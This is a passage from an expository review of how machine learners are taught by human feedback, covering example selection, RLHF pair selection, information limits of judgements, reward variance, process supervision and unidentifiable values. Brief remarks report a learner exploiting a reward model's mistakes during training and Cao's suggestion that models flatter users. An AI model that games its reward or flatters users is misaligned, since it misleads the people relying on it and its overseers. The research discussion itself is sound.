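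Even a partial mismatch between how teacher and learner see things can do harm. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of a teacher seeing things differently from the learner with the effect of a teacher's ignorance. In their set-up, called GRADE, a computer teacher reveals one labelled example of each category on a grid, and the learner labels the rest. The 480 human learners saw either a 6 × 6 grid of blank cells or a 7 × 7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs, and the categories filled either quadrants or columns. The researchers shuffled the teacher's copy of the grid to six different degrees, so an example from the middle of a category on the teacher's grid could land at the edge of it on the learner's. There were 24 conditions, with 20 people in each.

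People generally did better with a teacher whose grid resembled theirs. The effect was less clear when the categories were columns. For columns of blank cells, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59 across six teachers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Every teacher in the experiment was accurate, and the researchers simulated errors afterwards by altering the answer key. By this measure, people learned about as much from a teacher with an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8 as from a perfectly accurate teacher with an alignment of 0.3. Real mistakes might have confused people more, or made them distrust the teacher.

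Sucholutsky and colleagues also simulated a school with 1,000 learners and 30 teachers. Matching learners to teachers by both accuracy and alignment gave an average score of 38%, compared with 37% when every learner went to the most accurate teacher and 33% when the matching was random. The best possible matching gave 43%. Alignment matters in these experiments, but in this school, considering it raised the average score by only one percentage point over using accuracy alone.

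### How people choose examples

People who can choose examples don't choose the ones that teaching theory recommends. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. They first arranged photographs of 31 objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and marked each as graspable or not. They then held up cards to the robot, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot followed the cards with its gaze but learned nothing, which the participants didn't know.

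As in the earlier threshold examples, two cards next to the boundary would have been enough, but participants used about eight on average. Twenty began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable, five with some other object, and none with an object near the boundary. Most said afterwards that they wanted to start with clear examples. Fourteen began with examples from both classes and worked inwards from the extremes, which agrees with curriculum learning, the principle of teaching easy cases before hard ones. Another 14 went through the objects from one end to the other. The remaining three, all from the group that could explain their choices in ordinary language, showed only graspable objects, perhaps because they felt they had already stated the rule.

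Khan and colleagues argue that starting with extremes makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A learner that sees a mug and a sofa might conclude that colour decides the matter, or weight. In their model, the learner picks at random among all the thresholds, on any feature, that fit the examples so far. Two examples that are far apart on the right feature leave many thresholds on that feature in play, so the learner is more likely to pick one of them. If the true boundary is at 1/2, the best first pair is at a and 1 − a, where

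$$a=\frac{\sqrt{c^2+2c}-c+1}{2}$$

and c measures how many thresholds on irrelevant features still fit. If there are no irrelevant features, c = 0 and the teacher should start right at the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, c is 3 on average and the best pair is at 0.94 and 0.06. As examples accumulate, fewer irrelevant features fit by coincidence and the best pairs move inwards. Putting average values of c into the formula gives 0.82 for the upper example of the second pair, then 0.70 and 0.61.

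So the participants may have been teaching sensibly for a learner who had to rule out more possibilities than the classic model assumes. But Khan and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and it does not explain the 14 people who went from one end to the other.

### Instructing people to teach better

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tried to change how people teach. In their largest experiment, 160 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one, which was defined by raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. Up to 14 other features were irrelevant. The participants knew the rule, and the interface labelled their examples correctly, so they could go wrong only in choosing examples.

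Half of the 160 people received no advice, only the promise of extra pay for whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. Of these 80, 17 gave enough information to single out the rule, and just one did so with the fewest possible examples. The other 80 received step-by-step instructions for Goldman and Kearns's method, which starts with two contrasting angry faces and then shows faces that each have one relevant feature wrong. Of these, 41 singled out the rule, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. After that minimum number of examples, the robot's average accuracy was 82% with instructions and 39% without. The robot answered only when every rule that still fitted the examples gave the same answer, so these figures count "not sure" as a failure.

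Even the instructed teachers had trouble with the last step, because they had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. Many made mistakes without noticing. Of the 80, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 had followed the instructions perfectly. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person show the first two faces and the robot then ask about the remaining features one at a time.

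In a second experiment, 40 people read vaguer advice: only that their angry faces should differ as much as possible and that their other faces should be almost angry. They did better than people without advice but worse than people given steps to follow, and some were unsure when to stop.

Two further experiments used tasks with no known efficient method for finding the best examples. In one, 40 people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals using 50 photographs. Those advised to choose confusable pictures did better over the first few examples, but by the end both groups had trained the program almost perfectly. The advised group often chose a panda, which people find similar to a polar bear, but it was not a borderline case for this program because the program compared only colours. In the other experiment, on recognising a hand-drawn letter alpha, the advised group still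 had the more accurate program at the end.

Cakmak and Thomaz think untrained teachers do badly partly because they treat the machine like a human pupil. Many changed one feature of the face at a time. This would suit a person who can't track several changes at once, but it wastes examples on this robot. However, 16 of the teachers who received no advice questioned the robot and gave examples where it was unsure, which is close to the remedy that Devidze and colleagues recommend.

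### Learners whose workings nobody knows

Cakmak and Thomaz could write their instructions because they knew exactly how their robot learned, but nobody can yet write such instructions for a large language model. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) discuss black boxes, which are learners whose inner workings are hidden from the teacher. A teacher who cannot tell what such a learner has learned so far does no better than one who picks examples at random.

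Seeing the learner's answers helps a teacher greatly. Popordanoska and colleagues cite a theorem by Dasgupta and others about a teacher who repeatedly checks the learner's answers on all the items and adds some of the mistakes to the training set. The number of examples then exceeds the smallest teaching set by a factor that grows only with the logarithms of the number of items and the number of possible rules. For a threshold among a million items, the theorem's limit is about 720 examples at 95% confidence, while two would be enough for a teacher who understood the learner.

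A person can't inspect a million answers, so Popordanoska and colleagues propose summarising the learner as a short list of rules, usually 5 to 30, and asking the person for examples that the rules get wrong. The summary adds its own error. If it never differs from the learner's answers on more than 5% of items, the method guarantees only that the learner's final error will be at most 10%.

Letting the learner choose examples would be less work, but a learner that picks the items it is least sure of will rarely pick its confident mistakes. Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 red points in 25 clusters, scattered among 941 blue ones. After 140 queries, most of them near red clusters it had already found, the learner had missed other clusters entirely. A simulated supervisor who chose examples with the help of the summary uncovered most of the clusters. The experiments did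 not include real people, who might misread the rules or tire of them.

### Who chooses what evaluators compare

Evaluators of language models rarely choose their examples, so Khan's and Cakmak's findings probably apply better to the people who write sample answers for earlier stages of training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions left to the designers of the process: how to select the evaluators, write the instructions, limit the form of an answer, check the verdicts and combine them when evaluators disagree. Developers make these choices in very different ways, and their technical reports often give only partial reasons or none.

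An evaluator does not need to know a language model's learning rate, because the developers decide when training stops. The developers can follow Devidze and colleagues' advice and test the model during training, but the test needs a source of correct answers. If they ask the same evaluators to measure progress, the evaluators will count the code that crashes on 29 February as progress.

The pairs that evaluators see are usually chosen mechanically. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) describe developers generating a few answers to each request and having people compare either one pair or all of them. Because human verdicts cost much more than generated answers, Han and colleagues propose generating many more answers and collecting verdicts only on the most informative pairs. Going from four answers to twenty, for instance, raises the number of possible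 pairs from six to 190. Their method scores a selection of pairs by how precisely the verdicts would determine the parameters that matter most for the final model's performance. In tests on film reviews and a public set of assistant conversations, it needed fewer verdicts than common ways of choosing pairs.

Han and colleagues choose all the pairs before collecting any verdicts, while other methods choose pairs as the verdicts come in. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original version of RLHF trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This carries the risk that Popordanoska and colleagues describe. If all the reward models have learned to favor neat code, they will agree about the two subscription programs, and the system will be unlikely to ask people about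 them.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing which pairs of answers to judge. Each request had answers from 30 language models, which allow 435 pairs. The system predicts a score for each answer, with a margin of uncertainty, and updates the predictions after each batch of verdicts. The rules that worked best chose pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other, rather than pairs with the most uncertain outcome. They matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the verdicts. Khan's participants also preferred clear cases. Such pairs might suit human evaluators too, who should make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, but the study used a language model as the judge and did not test this.

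These methods reduce the number of judgments a learner needs, but their designers generally assume that those judgments are sound apart from random noise. Han and colleagues, for example, assume that evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores that reflect what people really prefer. If evaluators consistently prefer whichever version looks more professional, choosing better pairs will teach the learner that preference sooner.

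## How much information a judgement carries

Choosing pairs well reduces the number of verdicts needed, but each verdict can convey only a limited amount of information. Information theory measures that amount in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and k bits are enough to single out one of 2ᵏ. An evaluator who picks one of two programs therefore conveys at most one bit.

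Random mistakes lower the limit. If the evaluator picks the wrong program with probability e, a verdict conveys at most

$$C = 1-h(e),\qquad h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

C is the channel capacity, the most information a noisy means of communication can carry per use. The entropy h(e) is the uncertainty that the mistakes introduce. An evaluator who is wrong 25% of the time conveys about 0.19 bits per verdict. The careless evaluator in the first section, who was wrong 40% of the time, conveyed only about 0.03 bits.

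Suppose a learner has to find one target among a million and has no reason to favor any of them. Finding it takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits of information, so the learner needs at least 20 perfect comparisons, each of which halves the number of remaining targets. If a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, it needs at least 106 comparisons. Both figures assume ideal pairs, and real training usually needs more. Repeating the same question is especially inefficient. The careless evaluator took about 65 verdicts to settle one yes-or-no question with 95% reliability, although the capacity formula gives a minimum of only about 25.

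These minimums apply when whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the target. A teacher who knows the target can convey more through the choice of example. In the case of the 1,024 concepts with markers, the choice of item conveyed ten bits.

By this measure, an evaluator who always picks the wrong program is as informative as one who always picks the right one, because h(1) = 0. A learner that knows the evaluator is always wrong can reverse every verdict, but otherwise it will learn the wrong answers as fast as it would have learned the right ones.

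### Labels, demonstrations and critiques

Other kinds of feedback have higher limits than a comparison.

| Feedback | Most it can convey |
|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | 1 bit |
| The same choice, wrong at random a quarter of the time | 0.19 bits |
| Label with ten options | 3.3 bits |
| Ranking of four outputs | 4.6 bits |
| Pointing out the one faulty line in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Demonstration of 500 tokens, at 3 bits per token | 1,500 bits |

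*Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a common measure of label quality. The measure is the square root of the share of a learner's uncertainty about the correct labels that the imperfect labels remove. It can be used to compare labels that are sometimes wrong with labels that are sometimes missing. By the paper's formulas, a set of yes-or-no labels with a quarter wrong at random is worth as much as a correct set with 81% of the labels missing. With ten possible labels, the same error rate is equivalent to losing 48% of them. In experiments on finding names in text and answering questions, the measure correlated well with how much the labels improved a model. However, it assumes that errors are equally likely on every item, and evaluators who judge by appearance make more errors on some items than on others.

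Demonstrations convey more information than judgements because the learner can compare its prediction with the teacher's text at every token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the information in ordinary text at up to 16 bits per token for a model at the start of training, and about 3 bits for most of training. At 3 bits per token, a 500-token sample answer conveys 1,500 bits. But much of this information is about the teacher's choice of words and may have little to do with whether the answer is good.

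A correction shows where a fault is and what should replace it. If the learner already knows that exactly one of 100 lines is faulty, the verdict "this program has a bug" conveys nothing. Pointing to the line conveys 6.6 bits, and giving the replacement adds more information if the learner would not have expected it.

The four-digit lock from the first section shows how much a written critique can add. The learner's first guess is almost certain to be wrong, so the answer "right" or "wrong" conveys only 0.0015 bits on average. Pointing to the first wrong digit conveys about 0.5 bits, roughly 350 times as much, and reading out the code conveys 13.3 bits. But a critique can only convey what the teacher knows, so a page about a program's style will not help the learner avoid a crash that the teacher has missed.

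### One reward for a whole attempt

A learner may write thousands of words of reasoning and then receive a single reward that depends on whether the final answer is right. In the essay *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates how little information this reward can convey. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt conveys at most h(p) bits on average, where h is the binary entropy function. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but 0.08 bits when p is 1% and about 0.0002 bits when p is one in 100,000, because a learner that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from one more failure.

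Seeing the right answer conveys −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the learner would have found it alone. The lower that probability, the more information the answer conveys. At one in 100,000, it conveys 16.6 bits. Patel gives the example of a model that has to complete "The sky is". Training on text immediately gives the model the next word, "blue". If the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", the model may have to try much of a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.

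Even large training runs provide few bits by this count. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, allows one bit per attempt. A run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, which would provide less than a megabyte at the same rate. Thinking Machines tested whether such training needs much storage by freezing a model with 8 billion parameters and training only a small add-on with 3 million. The model learned as well as it did when all its parameters could change. This fits the estimate but does not measure the number of bits directly, since one parameter can store several.

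The learner may not receive even this much. In these runs, the training method compared the 32 attempts at each problem and rewarded those that did better than average. If all 32 fail, none is better than average, so the learner gets no signal. A learner that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 32 about 97% of the time.

Yet reinforcement learning works well on language models. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge notes that large gains can appear within ten training steps and offers an explanation, which the essay labels speculative. Ordinary text provides far more bits than rewards do, but most of them help the model predict incidental words, while all the bits in a reward are about success at the task. A pretrained model may also be close to the behaviour that developers want, so a few bits could be enough to find it. As evidence,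 Millidge points out that rewarding success works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

Millidge still accepts that rewards could not teach a model language from scratch. On this account, a shortage of bits limits how far feedback can move a model from its starting point, so developers train it on text that resembles the task before reinforcement learning. According to Patel, developers can also keep the success rate in a useful range by making the problems harder as the model improves, or by having it play an equally strong opponent so that it wins about half its games.

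### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model's scores can take any value in a range, so they could convey much more than a pass or fail. But if the scores for a learner's usual outputs are nearly equal, training makes little progress. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of these scores the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

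Here π is the learner and y and y′ are two of its outputs. A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it puts outputs in the right order, while the variance depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a learner writes a good program half the time and a bad one the other half. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 is perfectly accurate and has a variance of 0.25. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 is just as accurate, but its variance is 0.0001.

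Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. In the example, this makes the minimum time about 14 times as long for the second reward model. Low variance slows training because the learner adjusts its parameters in proportion to how much better than average an output scores. Developers can stretch scores that are all equally close together, but this helps little if the reward model separates only outputs that the learner almost never writes.

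A proof for a simplified learner, which has a separate adjustable number for each output, shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to score one good output far above the rest. The learner then moves quickly towards that output if it already produces it sometimes.

This is also why the best reward model depends on the learner. Suppose a task has two good programs, one short and one long, and two reward models that each give a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A learner that sometimes writes the short program but never the long one will improve quickly with the reward model that favors the short program, while the other model will give all its outputs the same score. The reverse is true for a learner that sometimes writes the long program but never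 the short one.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the ground truth instead of human judgement. They compared five ordinary reward models with one they had built to rank outputs perfectly but score them almost alike. The language model improved much more slowly with the perfect ranker. After one pass through the data, the variance of a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with real improvement, while its accuracy on the learner's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers designed to separate accuracy from variance.

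For about the first two passes, training with some of the less accurate reward models improved the learner more than training with the ground truth. This advantage faded with longer training because the learner began to exploit the reward models' mistakes. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in the scores that model gave, but it was too inaccurate to improve real quality as much. Accuracy therefore still matters, but a developer who compares reward models by accuracy alone may pick one that suits a different learner.

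### Judging the outcome or every step

An evaluator can also provide more information by judging each step of an attempt. Researchers call this process supervision, and call a single judgement of the result outcome supervision. A learner given only the outcome can sometimes work out which steps deserve the credit by comparing attempts. If two attempts differ only in their first step, and one scores 3 and the other 2, the first step must account for the difference.

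Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than process supervision. Their learner has a fixed set of attempts with total scores, and fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the totals. The proof assumes that the total is a sum over the steps. It also assumes that each step a policy might take appears often enough in the data, but not that each whole sequence of steps does. This matters because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length.

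Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found how many more attempts a learner needs when it sees only total scores instead of a reward for every step. With H steps, each worth up to one point, a learner that sees only total scores needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts to come within ε points of the best policy. The known minimum with a reward for every step is on the order of H³/ε². Outcome supervision therefore needs about H times as many attempts, or 100 times as many for a task with 100 steps. The hardest case in their proof has only two actions per step, with no uncertainty about their consequences, so the extra factor comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one number. When the learner sees only comparisons between two complete attempts, the number it needs grows with H and ε in the same way, apart from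 constants that depend on how people make comparisons.

The number of verdicts may matter more to human evaluators than the number of attempts. Process supervision takes H verdicts per attempt, so if it can reach its known minimum number of attempts, it needs about H⁴/ε² verdicts, the same as judging only outcomes.

The result is very different if an attempt succeeds only when every step is right. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong action, and the actions in the data were chosen at random. Only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and a failure reveals almost nothing about which steps were wrong, so each outcome conveys about 0.00002 bits on average. Ren and Xie prove that the number of attempts required grows as 2ᴴ for a task with H steps. By their formula, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate with 20 steps takes at least 262,144 attempts. An evaluator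 who judged every step could teach the whole task with 20 verdicts on a single attempt, since each verdict reveals the right action for that step.

A learner that already has some skill gets much more information from each outcome. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 steps in 12% of attempts, and an outcome conveys about 0.5 bits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an exponential gap can also arise for a learner that gathers its own data, in a setting where step rewards make learning easy. It also shows that the two kinds of supervision are almost equivalent under a condition similar to Jia and colleagues'.

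Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies a different obstacle, the fading of an early step's influence on the result. In this model, at most a share η of the detectable difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step. With n outcomes and an initial difference Δ², an evaluator can assess a step only if the number of steps after it is at most about

$$\frac{\ln(n\,\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

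With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and about 32 for η = 0.7. Nothing fades if each step leads with certainty to a different next state.

However, a step whose influence has faded also matters less to the outcome. In the first of these cases, whether a step 110 steps from the end is good or bad changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A developer who cares only about the result therefore loses little by misjudging that step, although such losses could add up over many steps. The limit matters more to someone who wants the reasoning itself to be sound.

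*The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, examines models that learn to judge chains of reasoning in which no step is redundant. It argues that training a checker on whole chains of n steps takes more examples than training it on individual steps, by a factor proportional to n/log n, and reports a measured factor of 6.7 for chains of 20 steps. Step-by-step labels would still have taken more human effort in that case, because they cut the number of chains by a factor of 6.7 but required 20 verdicts for each, or about three times as many verdicts in total.

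*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a checker may learn to track which steps of a solution are correct without labels for those steps. The checker writes out its reasoning about the solution, predicts whether the result is right, and receives a reward only for the prediction. If the result depends almost entirely on which steps are correct, reasoning that predicts it well must contain information about the steps. The argument fails if the predictions remain poor or if the connection between steps and results is weak, for example because two mistakes often cancel out.

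### Whether limited capacity creates an error floor

When each judgement carries less information, more judgements are required. Wenjun Cao, an independent researcher, argues that a lack of information also creates an error floor that more judgements cannot lower. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models an evaluator as a channel with two stages. The evaluator first forms a judgement of what people want and then expresses it, and the channel can carry no more information than its narrower stage. If the evaluator can only press one of two buttons, for example, each judgement carries at most one bit.

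The floor follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates information to error. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, the learner guesses one from the feedback, and P is the probability that the guess is wrong. Someone who knew the target could then correct the learner with a short message. It would take at most one bit to say whether the guess was right, and at most log₂ M more bits to name the target if it was wrong. On average, the message takes at most 1 + P log₂ M bits. It has to remove all the uncertainty that remains after the feedback, which is log₂ M − I, where I is the information in the feedback. Therefore

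$$\log_2 M - I \le 1 + P\log_2 M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P \ge 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 M}$$

I cannot exceed the channel's capacity C. If each wrong guess costs at least L, the expected loss is at least

$$L\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

With 1,024 targets, log₂ M is 10. If the capacity is 4 bits and a wrong guess has a loss of 1, the floor on expected loss is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would require a capacity of at least 8 bits.

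The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". But in the proof, the learner gets only one piece of feedback about each target. Elsewhere in the paper, Cao considers a larger dataset whose total information grows with the number of labels, though each label concerns a new, independently drawn target.

If several judgements concern the same target and their errors are independent, n judgements can convey up to nC bits. In the example, two judgements lower the floor from 0.5 to 0.1, and three remove it. The number actually needed depends on the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator names the right target half the time and otherwise names a random wrong one. Each judgement then conveys almost exactly 4 bits, and a learner that receives only one is wrong half the time, which matches the floor of 0.5. In ten judgements, the evaluator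 names the right target at least twice about 99% of the time, while the same wrong target rarely comes up twice, so the learner can identify the right one almost every time.

Another evaluator might sort the 1,024 targets reliably into 16 groups of 64 and always name the correct group. This also conveys 4 bits, but every further label repeats them, so the learner still has to guess among 64 targets and is wrong 98% of the time. More labels from the misinformed evaluator in the first section also eventually stop helping, because that evaluator's verdicts together cannot contain more information about the target than the mistaken view behind them. Value differences that no feedback can reveal, and errors that all evaluators share, likewise set a minimum error that more labels cannot reduce. Cao's conclusion is right in these cases, but the reason is that the judgements repeat the same information,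 not that each one carries few bits.

Cao's formula would apply to a request that receives a single judgement and whose right answer is unrelated to any other request. RLHF usually assumes that thousands of judgements reflect a common standard, and the reward model pools them, so the formula does not establish a floor for RLHF in general. There are also no measured values to put into it, because Cao leaves estimating evaluators' capacity to future work. Cao also suggests that models flatter users because training continues after the useful information has run out, but the theorem does not show this.

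### Agreement among many people

A common standard may be hard to reach if many people have to agree on it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much a group has to communicate to agree. The group consists of N agents, some human and some AI, who assess a situation against M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each agent starts with its own beliefs and information about how well the situation meets each objective. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them differ by at most ε in their estimates for every objective.

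Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents have to exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log_2(1/\epsilon)\ \text{bits}$$

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For 10 objectives, 5 agents and ε = 0.01, the expression is about 1,700. For 1,000 objectives and 100 agents, with the same ε, it is about 66 million. The true minimums are these figures multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

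The agents in this result are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without interference, so ordinary people would presumably need more communication. But Nayebi proves only that some objectives and starting beliefs are this hard to agree on, and people's actual values might be easier. Under further assumptions, including that each message changes the listener's beliefs only moderately, the minimum is larger and also grows with the number of situations the agents have to consider and the distance between their starting beliefs.

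Nayebi concludes that developers should seek consensus on a small list of values instead of trying to encode all human values. The theorem supports this as a way to save effort, but it does not show that full agreement is impossible. The same paper gives a procedure by which rational agents always come to agree, and the number of messages grows only polynomially with the numbers of agents, objectives and situations. Nayebi also defines success as the agents' estimates being close to one another, so they could succeed by agreeing on a wrong estimate.

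## Inferring values from teachers who make mistakes

A model that imitated its evaluators would copy their mistakes. Reward inference is meant to avoid this. The learner assumes some link between a person's wants and actions, then searches for the wants that best explain the actions. When the evidence is a person performing a task, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. RLHF does much the same with evaluators' choices, training a reward model to assign scores that would explain them.

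The usual link is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model, in which people are more likely to take an action the more it is worth to them:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1 and 95% when β = 3. For a choice between two outputs with β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

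The model allows for random slips, but it treats a consistent error as a preference. If, nine times out of ten, evaluators choose the neat program that crashes, the learner concludes that they value it more. Inferring people's mistakes along with their values would be better, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to do this.

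### Different values behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including all the person's skill, biases and errors. If R is the person's reward function, p the planner and π the behaviour, then p(R) = π. The learner observes only π and has to infer both p and R. For any R, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so observation alone does not rule out any values.

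A shopper heading home can take a street with a bakery or one without. On the bakery street, the shopper then chooses whether to buy a cake. If the shopper takes the bakery street and buys a cake, at least five explanations fit those choices.

| What the shopper wants | How the shopper chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | Plans both moves well |
| To avoid cake | Fails to foresee the temptation, then gives in |
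| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| To make exactly these two moves | Does whatever is most rewarding at each step |
| To avoid cake | Plans both moves perfectly, but to get the worst result |

An assistant acting on the first explanation would have a cake ready, while one acting on the second would suggest the other street. More observation could help separate these two, since a shopper who wants to avoid cake might choose the other street when deciding a day ahead. But the last explanation reverses both the values and the planner of the first, so the two predict the same behavior in every situation, and no amount of observation can separate them.

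When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for the reversed explanation is the original program with two signs flipped, so it is almost exactly as short.

The habit explanation is also nearly as simple as possible. Any planner and reward function that fit the shopper's behaviour can generate it, so a program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The habit explanation consists of that shortest program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. The same argument applies to the explanation that the shopper wants to make exactly these moves. These results can fail in a programming language designed to make the right explanation very short,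 but they hold in any language that expresses simple operations, such as ignoring the reward, briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these alternatives. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They leave this as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor gives no way to choose between an explanation and its reverse.

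A machine with no information about which reward function is right cannot avoid the risk of a large loss either. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Assumptions that rule out wrong explanations

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from behaviour alone, about what counts as a sensible want or an error. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would let a machine infer the rest.

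The noisily rational model assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Its formula depends only on β times the value, so a person with β = 1 and values of 2 and 1 behaves exactly like a person with β = −1 and values of −2 and −1. Researchers exclude the second person by requiring β to be positive, which builds the assumption into the model.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program with more detailed assumptions. It infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together from movements around a simple grid, assuming that the person otherwise plans sensibly. A few actions often have several possible explanations. The researchers compared the program's explanations with those of human judges who saw the same actions. Agreement with the judges indicates that the program shares their assumptions, but not that the inferred preferences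 are right.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a similar problem in economics. Researchers cannot determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience from behaviour unless they make assumptions about some of them. For instance, if they assume that a player cares only about winning the game, they can infer how likely the player thinks different serves are to succeed. Some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances hold under every explanation that fits the observed behaviour, so a learner may not need to identify the right one.

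Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examine how much an observer can learn about a user who misperceives results. The user repeatedly chooses among options, each of which succeeds with some probability μ. A success seems like a success with probability u, and a failure seems like a success with probability v. To the user, the option therefore appears to succeed with probability

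$$\nu = u\mu+v(1-\mu)=v+(u-v)\mu$$

Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. To a user who mistakes every good meal for a bad one and vice versa, the rates appear to be 20% and 60%. This user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if those were the true rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two users apart.

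If good meals are more likely than bad ones to seem good (u > v), and the user's bias is the same for both restaurants, the better restaurant always appears better. With u = 0.75 and v = 0.25, for example, the apparent rates are 65% and 45%. The observer can then learn which restaurant is better for the user, but not by how much. If the user forgives bad meals at only one restaurant, the worse one can again appear better.

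People with confirmation bias are more likely to explain away an option's failures when they expect it to succeed. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a biased user who already thought highly of it sticks with it. The test requires a model of the user's starting beliefs and deliberately gives real people bad results. It also cannot detect a fixed bias in a user who recognises every failure but misses some successes. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

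Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help researchers infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds, or she may want Bob to win and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could check her code to see whether she had based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. They would have to know what brain signals represent to do the same for a person.

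### Reward functions that feedback cannot tell apart

Even a perfect model of the person can leave the reward function uncertain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited feedback of a given kind. They treat each kind of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that feedback can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity is harmless when both lead to the same result in the developers' intended application.

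One harmless case is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving:

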